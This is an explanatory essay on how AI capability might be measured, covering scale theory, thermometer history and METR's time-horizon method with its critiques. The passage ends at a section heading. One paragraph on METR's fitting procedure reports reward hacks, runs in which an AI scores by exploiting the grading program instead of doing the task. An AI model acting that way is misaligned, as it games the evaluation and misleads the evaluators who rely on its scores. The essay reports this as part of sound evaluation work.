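# Units for measuring and forecasting AI capability: human task time, training compute, expert belief and probability

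## What would a unit of AI capability have to do?

AI capability is what an AI system can do, such as write programs, answer questions and finish work without help. Companies, governments and researchers want to know how fast capability is growing and when it will reach some level that matters to them. Answering in numbers requires a unit, and the field has not agreed on one. Forecasters instead use four kinds of number: the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured in hours of human work; the amount of arithmetic used to train it; the pooled opinions of experts; and probabilities assigned to dates and thresholds.

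A test score is evidence about capability, but it is easy to read too much into it. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), published in 2020, is a wide-ranging exam for language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it and the later GPT-4 scored 86.4%, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). GPT-4 is surely the more capable model, but we can't tell from these scores whether it is twice as capable.

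### Order, intervals and a true zero

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the standard account of his classification. An ordinal scale records only order. The Mohs scale ranks mineral hardness from 1 to 10, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. Any rescaling that keeps the values in order (a monotone transformation) preserves the information in an ordinal scale. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences in the thing measured. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, keeps equal steps equal. A ratio scale, such as length or mass, also has a true zero, and the only change that loses no information is multiplication by a positive number, such as the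 2.54 that converts inches to centimetres.

We can therefore test any numerical claim by asking whether a permitted rescaling can make it false. If so, the claim is about the scale rather than the quantity measured. Water at 60 °C seems twice as hot as water at 30 °C, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6.

A unit that only ranks models is enough to tell which one is better, but telling whether progress is speeding up means comparing this year's gain with last year's, which requires a unit with equal intervals. Suppose three successive models score 10, 20 and 30 on a test. Progress looks steady, but squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 900, which looks like acceleration, and taking their square roots makes progress seem to slow. The models rank the same way in all three cases, so if the test establishes only their order, we can't tell which rate of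 progress is right.

Calling one model "twice as capable" as another also requires a scale with a true zero. GPT-3 scores 43.9% on MMLU and GPT-4 scores 86.4%, a ratio of about two. But random guessing earns 25%, and measured from that level the scores are 18.9 and 61.4 points, a ratio of more than three. Chance level isn't a true zero of capability either, because a model that only guesses at exam questions can still write passable sentences.

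Stevens's scale types came with rules about which calculations a researcher may perform. One rule, as *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* states it, forbids comparing the average temperatures of two groups of places when the instrument can only rank temperatures. Statisticians have long disputed such rules, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complained that people who built statistical software around the typology had not answered the old criticisms. The dispute doesn't justify a claim that changes when someone relabels the axis.

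### How temperature got its degrees

Temperature once had no good scale either. Early instruments, which historians call thermoscopes, showed which of two things was hotter but not by how much. According to *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011), the difference between a thermoscope and a true thermometer became clear only with Joseph Black's work around 1760. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher of science Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same name, quotes the astronomer Edmond Halley, who complained in 1693 that thermometer makers graduated their instruments by "Standards kept by each particular Workman".

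The remedy was to tie every instrument to the same fixed points, but those points were hard to establish. When the Royal Society appointed a committee on the matter in 1776, the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, spent four weeks shaking the dissolved air out of a flask of water. The water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled, according to Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*.

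Settling the fixed points did not settle what lay between them. The NYU notes reproduce Chang's comparison of three thermometers, all set to agree at 0 and 100:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

If someone heats a bath so that a mercury thermometer rises in equal steps, a water thermometer rises by 5 degrees, then 21, then 31, then 43. The warming therefore appears steady on the mercury scale but accelerating on the water scale. Both thermometers rank the temperatures in this table in the same order. Just above freezing, however, water contracts as it warms, so a water thermometer gets even the order wrong.

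Chang calls the difficulty of choosing a thermometer fluid the problem of nomic measurement. To read temperature off the height of a column of fluid, one needs the law that connects the two, but to test that law one must already know the temperatures. De Luc tried to solve this by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which he expected to settle at the midpoint, 40 on his 80-degree scale. Mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he chose mercury as the closest. But he had assumed that a given amount of heat always raises water by the same number of degrees, which the chemist John Dalton denied. The physicist Ernst Mach later concluded that there was no fact about which fluid expands evenly until someone picked a standard fluid.

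In the 1840s, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault used a less demanding test: whether thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed it. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354 °C. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within about 0.3 °C. This made air thermometers the better instrument, although thermometers of one type can agree perfectly and still all distort the same part of the scale.

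Theory eventually supplied a unit of temperature that comparing thermometers could not. In 1848 William Thomson's *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory* defined the degree by the work that an ideal heat engine performs. A unit of heat that falls by one degree yields the same work anywhere on this scale, whatever substance the engine contains. The scale had equal steps but no true zero, because the greatest possible cold lay infinitely far down it. In 1854 Thomson, by then working with James Joule, redefined temperature so that the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat a perfect engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other, T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂. This gave "twice as hot" a meaning, and the modern kelvin scale descends from this definition.

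Temperature intervals that are equal under one definition are not equal under the other. Under the second, the work that a unit of heat yields over a small fall dT is proportional to dT/T. The sum of these amounts grows with the logarithm of T, so equal steps on the 1848 scale are equal ratios on the later one. Both scales are absolute in Thomson's sense, since neither depends on a particular substance, so the choice between them had to rest on something else. Thomson called the assumption behind the later scale "more convenient". The figures in the NYU notes show that this scale also stayed within half a degree of the air thermometer between 0 and 300 °C.

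### A good ruler for the wrong thing

Even a perfect scale can measure a different quantity from the one people care about. Psychologists call the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure its construct validity. For example, a statistical model may fit the answers to an English comprehension questionnaire well and give repeatable scores, but this does not establish that the scores measure comprehension. Psychologists look for evidence of that by checking whether different tests of the supposed ability agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a stricter definition from Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in results.

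An AI model that saw the exam questions during training can score well for the wrong reason. A subtler mistake is to treat a ratio of one quantity as a ratio of another. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could complete tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5 could complete tasks that take about three hours. Lee divides the second time by the first and says that GPT-5's tasks are 5,400 times "harder" (the quotation marks are Lee's). The figure is valid as a ratio of durations, because time has a true zero. It is a ratio of difficulty, or of capability, only if difficulty grows in proportion to time, which task times alone cannot show.

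### The four candidates

Human task time measures outcomes, expressing what a system gets done as the time a suitably skilled person needs for the same task. The best-known version comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which paid programmers to do tasks and timed them. METR uses a model's successes and failures on those tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

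Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, in FLOP (floating-point operations), that a developer used to train a model. It works well as a scale because operations can be counted and zero means zero. But it measures an input, and training methods differ in how much capability they get out of the same compute. Thomson rejected a similar standard for a perfect thermometer, that it rise equally for equal additions of heat. He said this was impossible because bodies differ in how much they warm for the heat they receive.

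Pooled expert belief summarizes opinion by combining several people's answers to a question into one, for instance by taking the median. It has no unit of its own, since the result may be a year or a percentage chance, depending on the question. It can also change because the panel changed, even if AI systems have not.

Probability mass measures uncertainty about some other quantity. A forecaster divides a total of 1 among the possible outcomes, and might put 0.2 on an event happening before 2028, 0.5 on the ten years after that, and 0.3 on later or never. Stevens placed probability on what he called an absolute scale, which means it can't be rescaled the way metres can be converted to feet. Probability has the strictest scale of the four units, but it contains no information about capability until the forecaster specifies the event. Pooled belief is often expressed as probability, but the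 two differ because a single forecaster can assign probabilities without any pooling.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a value in only two of the four units. METR's table of January 2026 gives it a time horizon of 214 minutes at 50%. Training it also took a definite number of operations, although OpenAI has not published the figure. It has no value in expert belief or probability, because a belief or probability has to be about a particular claim, and a model is not a claim.

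A question about probability can be answered once it names an event, such as GPT-5 completing a particular eight-hour programming task at the first attempt, or some model reaching a time horizon of one working week by the end of 2027. The answer still expresses a forecaster's belief. Two careful people may give 0.3 and 0.6 for the same model and task. Once they know the result, both should move to 0 or 1, even though GPT-5 has not changed.

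### Why people want one unit, and why others doubt there is one

It is reasonable to want a single unit of AI capability. As models improve, a given test stops separating the best ones. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU, where about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Its successors are harder, but Lee points out that there is no obvious way to say how much harder, and a trend that spans several generations of models needs a common yardstick. Comparisons between companies need one too, because otherwise each developer can report the tests on which its own model does best, which is close to Halley's complaint about the workmen. And a public commitment to add safeguards once a developer's models reach a certain level is binding only if outsiders can check the level.

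The first doubt is that "capability" covers many abilities. If one model is better at mathematics and another at running a long errand on the web, even their ranking depends on the mix of tasks, and measurement can't settle which mix to use. Lee adds that tests favour tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while much real work depends on other people and has shifting goals. He expects the gap between the capabilities people can measure and those they care about to grow.

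A deeper doubt is whether capability is a quantity at all. Joel Michell has argued that psychologists never seriously tested whether attributes such as intelligence are quantities, and assumed they were because their methods needed it. Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied that the statistical models behind modern tests make predictions that can fail, so when those predictions succeed, they are indirect evidence of a real quantity. Michell's argument applies to AI with little change. It may be possible to rank AI systems by capability, at least roughly, without there being any fact about how much more capable one is than another.

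Thermometry is the optimists' best case because it, too, began without secure foundations. It developed through what Chang calls epistemic iteration, in which scientists start from a standard they cannot justify and use it to build a better one, which then corrects the first. In the nineteenth century Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, a thermocouple and alcohol thermometers. Each instrument was open to doubt, but the results converged at around −40 °C. Their agreement was some evidence of accuracy because all the instruments were meant to measure the same quantity. A time horizon, a count of FLOP and a panel's median date measure different things, so when they diverge there may be no error to correct.

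## How is human task time turned into a score for an AI?

METR calculates an AI's time horizon from attempts by people and the AI at the same tasks. The time people take sets each task's length, and the AI's attempts show how long tasks can get before it starts to fail them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR has since added tasks and corrected the statistics but kept the basic idea.

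### Timing the people

The original study used 170 tasks from three collections. The 66 shortest take a person between one and 30 seconds, and one of these is to identify which of four files is a shell script. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take from a minute to about 30 hours and are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another. The last seven, from a collection called RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each. A program marks the AI's work on every task.

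In January, METR (2026) released a larger suite called Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous suite.

METR pays professionals in these fields to attempt the tasks and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can.

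The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took on successful attempts. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the task counts as 60 minutes long, while an ordinary average would give 75. The geometric mean keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. One of the original paper's main authors wrote in a later note for METR that ordinary averages would increase the measured task lengths by about 25%.

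Failed human attempts don't count toward the task time. In the original study, people made 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and succeeded in 286. METR says it left out the failures because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

Some tasks have no usable human time, because nobody tried them or nobody finished. For these, a METR researcher estimates how long a person would take, sometimes with an expert's help. Estimates are most common for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured times for only five.

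### Fitting the curve

METR tests an AI model by connecting it to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and manages how it uses them. The model attempts each task several times, and METR scores each run as a pass or a fail. METR reports six runs per task in one place and "typically 8" in another.

The score measures a model and its scaffold together, so changing the scaffold affects the result. When METR switched from its own testing software to a system built by the UK's AI Security Institute, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes on the same tasks. The uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely, so this increase may be noise, but two other models did significantly better under the old software.

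METR also has to deal with reward hacks, runs in which the AI scores points by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. Software and people look for suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide how to score them. An evaluator could count such a run as a success or a failure, or discard it, and the choice can change the measured time horizon of a model that cheats often.

The passes and fails go into a formula for the chance of success:

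logit(p) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the chance that the AI succeeds at a task, and t is the task's human time. The logit of p is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), so it is zero when success and failure are equally likely. METR finds h and β separately for each AI. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how much the odds fall each time the task doubles in length.

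Take an AI with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6. A 30-minute task is one doubling shorter than the horizon, so the logit is 0.6 and the chance of success is about 65%. To find the 80% horizon, run the formula backwards. The logit of 80% is ln 4, or about 1.39, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. Halving 60 minutes 2.31 times leaves about 12 minutes, a fivefold drop. Kwa and colleagues found about the same gap in their data. (METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, which would make this β about 0.87 and leave both horizons where they are.)

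The gap depends heavily on the slope β. With β = 0.4 and the same 60-minute horizon, the 80% horizon would be about five and a half minutes.

METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Many tasks are variations on each other, such as crosswords of different sizes, so METR groups tasks into about 80 families. It gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. To estimate uncertainty, METR repeatedly draws families, tasks and attempts at random from its data and refits the curve. The 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the results.

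The formula assumes that every doubling of human time lowers the logit of the AI's chance of success by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and found that tasks become barely harder for AI as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes. This bears on whether equal ratios of human time represent equal gains in capability.

### What a two-hour horizon means

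An AI's two-hour horizon describes how hard a task it can do, measured by the time a human would need. The most common misreading is that the AI can work unattended for two hours. When AI agents succeed at a task, they are usually several times faster than people.

The 50% success rate that defines an AI's time horizon mostly reflects which tasks the AI can do, more than luck from one attempt to the next. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon under the older suite was about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

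A long task has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could solve them at the same time. METR has in mind tasks like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

The time horizon in METR's famous chart covers a fairly narrow range of work: software and research tasks. When METR applied the method elsewhere, horizons in mathematics were similar, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models process images poorly. An AI therefore has different time horizons for different kinds of work.

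### From seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released from 2019 to 2025. The longest horizon doubled about every seven months, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the leading models, reached about 50 minutes. They projected that if the trend continued, an AI would be able to do tasks that take a person one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

These are some of the values METR published with Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, in order of the models' release:

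| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, then reached 11 hours 59 minutes. Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for this measurement and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

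The doubling time depends on where the series starts. With the new tasks, it was 196 days for a series starting in 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The differences are larger when expressed as annual growth in the horizon, which is 3.6-fold, about sevenfold and 17-fold respectively.

Some of the drop in doubling time came from the change of tasks rather than from faster progress. On the old suite, the doubling time from 2023 was 165 days for mostly the same models. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones and so measure a slightly different trend. It gave an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time from 2023 but none for the 89-day figure, which is based on models released over less than two years.

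### How the analysis moves the score

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The procedure had penalized steep slopes, a common statistical precaution called regularization, which made every curve a little too shallow. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, and a shallower curve that still fits the model's successes on them falls to 50% at a longer task length. The mistake therefore inflated the horizons of the best models, and it lowered those of weak models. Removing the penalty reduced recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the horizons of the later models in the table above are somewhat too high.

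Even after the fix, the formula does not handle failures on very short tasks well. The best AIs sometimes fail tasks that take a person seconds, but the formula implies that they should almost never do so. It can fit these failures only by making the whole curve shallower. To test the effect, METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better than the real one, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

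METR then tried about a dozen other ways to fit the data. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The alternative that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit was simpler than METR's own method because it used a single slope for all models.

A few tasks can also change a model's 50% horizon by several hours. About 15% of the suite is public, so a model might have seen those tasks in training. Leaving them out changed most models' horizons by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks (out of 228), where Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine.

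### Running out of long tasks

Fitting a success curve requires tasks that the AI fails. None of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 takes more than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Beyond that point, the task length at which the curve crosses 50% depends more on the shape of the formula than on METR's observations. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

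Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the headline numbers: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. That doubling time would mean about tenfold growth in a year. The reported figures are third-hand and come without intervals, so they are best taken as rough.

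Longer tasks solve one problem but make it harder to measure how long humans take. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours. Three attempts at each of twenty 40-hour tasks would take about as long, and some would fail. So as longer tasks are added, the measure will probably rely more on estimates of human time and less on timed attempts.

### Whose time?

Witkin claims in *Against the METR graph* that METR bases its results on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". METR describes the people it pays as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities, which lends some support to the charge of bias.

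METR's data also show that an AI's score depends heavily on whose time is measured. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. A maintainer knows where past bugs were and how the pieces fit together. METR's timings come from people without that knowledge, and METR says a two-hour task should be read as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. An AI with a ten-hour horizon on that basis might have a horizon of two hours or less if maintainers were timed instead. If horizons double every 131 days, a factor of 5 equals about 10 months of progress and a factor of 18 about a year and a half.

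If these factors are the same for short and long tasks, they move the whole line up or down without changing its slope. This is METR's main defence of its baselines. According to the METR note, the important results were the long-run slope and the date it pointed to, and the horizon of any one model was never precise. Task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors in individual times barely change the slope.

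The individual task times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. This noise also biases the longest recorded times upward, because a task is more likely to be among them if its time came out too high. Correcting for this bias might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, although METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

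Discarding failed human attempts biases horizons in the opposite direction. If someone gives up on a task after ten hours, that is evidence that the task is long, and METR's method ignores it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis of the human times, found that counting the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. An error in all the times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which is good evidence for METR's defence.

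The slope could still be wrong if stronger people tended to attempt the harder tasks, because long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised a related worry that, because most of the long tasks have no measured times, a consistent error in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The seven-month trend up to 2025 therefore seems fairly safe from Witkin's objection, but the faster recent trend seems less safe.

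### Clean tasks and messy work

Witkin's other complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic, and he can cite METR in support. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that a program scores every task, that no task involves other agents, and that few involve a scarce resource or a penalty for mistakes. Real work often differs in all of these ways.

METR tried to measure how much this matters by rating its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This evidence is limited because even the messiest tasks had to be ones that a program could score. In later work, METR found that AI agents did much worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

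The gap may also last, because AI companies improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Any task that a program can score can be used for this training. According to the METR note, to avoid any overstatement of the models' abilities, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies build for training, which is hard.

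The November update tested some work that calls for judgment. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America reports. Neither result gives a horizon in hours, but both concern work that an automated AI researcher would have to do.

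Companies have begun to publish figures from real use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents succeed by themselves at the company's research tasks. In October, the estimated success rate was 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. These rates imply a 50% horizon of around two or three hours, compared with a reported work week on METR's tasks. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

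In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that the benchmark is badly misleading about real work. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and at about nine minutes inside Google.

Some of the gap probably comes from differences in whose working time is measured. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect people who know the company's code, the same tasks would take METR's contractors several times longer. Naam allows for this, and says estimates put the difference at up to a factor of ten. He finds discrepancies of more than thirtyfold at 80% success, so the gap is real, but its size is hard to determine because his benchmark figure is itself extrapolated from a different capability index.

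It is less clear whether AI is also improving more slowly at real work. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. If METR's formula applied with β = 0.6, the slope in the earlier example, the horizon would have doubled about 1.75 times in seven months, or once every four months, which is about as fast as on METR's chart. Naam finds that the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the chart predict. Both can be true if the agents can now do more of the hard tasks but are not much more reliable on the easy ones.

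### Half right

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus calls the tasks diverse, interesting and often challenging, but he thinks the chart's premise is flawed. He finds it odd to measure a problem's difficulty by how long an expert takes to solve it, and to grade an AI by the length of the problems it gets right half the time.

METR has some evidence for the first choice, since human time predicts success and failure across its own suite, but this doesn't hold everywhere. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, even though price should rise with the hours an engineer needs. The METR note says its author still doesn't know why.

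METR shares many of the concerns about the 50% bar. It says in the note that an AI with a horizon of several hours can't necessarily be trusted with tasks of that length. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. The AI in the earlier example has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, but its 98% horizon, calculated with the same formula, is about 40 seconds.

That 40-second figure is unreliable, however, which is why METR doesn't report such figures. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no scoring errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero. The 50% horizon is much easier to measure. The alternative curves gave estimates that differed by up to 35% at that level, compared with up to a factor of two at 80%.

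METR adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability. The similar rates are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve, which has only two parameters. If a model gets better at very hard tasks and nothing else changes, the curve becomes shallower and the model's 80% horizon can fall. METR acknowledges this in its note and says a more flexible curve would be better, but the suite has too few tasks to support one.

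## Is a doubling of task time always the same gain in capability?

METR usually draws its time-horizon chart on a logarithmic axis, where the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two. A reader could measure capability in minutes, so that an AI with a four-hour horizon is twice as capable as one with a two-hour horizon, or in doublings, so that every doubling is an equal gain. Time has a true zero, so four hours is twice two hours, but capability need not rise in proportion to either the minutes or the number of doublings.

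Treating capability as proportional to minutes of task time leads to odd results. After METR's correction of March 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. By that measure, this one update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but the same problem arises in any series that keeps doubling, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, because the latest step is always as large as all the earlier progress combined.

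One way out is to suppose that human time grows exponentially with difficulty:

t = 2^(d − a)

Suppose each extra unit of task difficulty doubles the time a person needs, and each extra unit of ability halves it. A doctoral student might solve in an hour a maths problem that a school-leaver could solve only after months of study, but few people would call the student hundreds of times better at maths. If this model is right, a time horizon that doubles every seven months means that AI capability rises steadily, by one unit every seven months. The horizon grows exponentially because the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty.

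Some evidence supports this view. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the revised version of METR's first paper, reports that people's times on a task are roughly log-normal, so they tend to differ by factors rather than by fixed numbers of minutes. METR's Thomas Kwa has also argued, in the discussion under *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025), that complicated tasks break down into several simpler ones. Getting groceries, for example, means driving to the shop, shopping and driving home. If each task consists of several tasks from the level of complexity below, time multiplies at each level.

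But neither point proves that a doubling is always the same gain. Someone who thinks a task twice as long is twice as hard can accept both points. Thomson's two temperature scales were related in the same way, with equal steps on one matching equal ratios on the other. He had to choose between them on other grounds.

### Priced by the hour

The best argument for measuring capability in task time is that employers pay for work by the hour. METR describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. An AI that finishes a four-hour job saves twice as much in wages as one that finishes a two-hour job. If capability means the ability to do useful work, time may be the right unit, and the exponential growth in time horizons is then exponential growth in capability.

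That works for a single job. Across a whole firm, the value of a doubling also depends on how many hours of work the firm has in tasks of each length. Suppose a firm has 100 hours a week of tasks that take one to two hours, 100 of tasks that take two to four, and 100 of tasks that take four to eight. If an AI could do every task up to its horizon, raising the horizon from one hour to two would free 100 hours a week, and so would raising it from two to four or from four to eight. If the firm instead had the same number of tasks in each band, the same AI progress would free twice as many hours with each doubling as with the one before.

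METR also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. A person may have to step in half as often, but each intervention takes longer because the AI has written more code and fails in more complicated ways. Kwa wrote under the same post that he wouldn't be surprised if a doubling made work only about 1.2 times faster on tasks much longer than the horizon. To replace this guess with a measurement, researchers would have to record how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking what it wrote.

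### From 3 minutes to 30

Whether doublings are equal steps is partly a question that data can answer. METR's formula treats them as equal steps in the log-odds of success. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Their first model is

logit(p) = α − β f(log₂ t)

where α is the AI's ability and f converts human time into difficulty for AIs. METR's formula is the special case in which f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let f be a spline, a smooth curve that can bend, and required only that it never fall as time increases. All 26 AIs share the same curve. METR had already tried splines, but with a separate one for each AI, and they predicted no better than straight lines.

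The second model comes from item response theory, the branch of statistics that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. In this model, the curve f gives the average difficulty of tasks of a given length, and individual tasks and families of related tasks can lie above or below it. The model also accounts for how little new information repeated attempts provide. In 83% of cases, an AI either passed every run of a task or failed every run, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

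To check whether the more flexible models were just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, and both models beat the straight line on all 12.

The curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. AIs with 4-minute and 15-minute horizons have similar chances of success on tasks of any given length.

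Most of the improvement in prediction came from AIs of the GPT-4 era, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the three curves are nearly the same. So the finding changes estimates of past progress more than the scores of current systems.

Part of the flat stretch may come from how METR timed people. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That time has little to do with a task's difficulty, so if it varies from task to task, it would weaken the relationship between time and difficulty in this range.

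Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities (α) themselves. After a simple change of units, these almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). The new horizons matched them less closely. METR's chart may therefore show ability accurately but have slightly wrong time labels.

"The same gain" now means an equal step up the chart, which multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example, one doubling multiplies the odds by about 1.8. This raises an AI's success rate from 50% to 65%, or from 90% to 94%. These gains are equal on this scale, but a company that can't tolerate mistakes might value the second far more. It remains open whether equal steps in log-odds, which are equal gains in the ability to pass METR's tasks, are also equal gains in capability.

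Doublings of task time can't all be equal gains in capability. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do everything human experts can do, at the chosen success rate, would have an infinite time horizon without being infinitely capable. Today's AIs would be infinitely many doublings away from that finite level of capability, so later doublings would have to be smaller gains than earlier ones. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so its data can't show where the gains begin to shrink. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the roughly linear relationship to continue for longer tasks.

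### Does the method create the trend?

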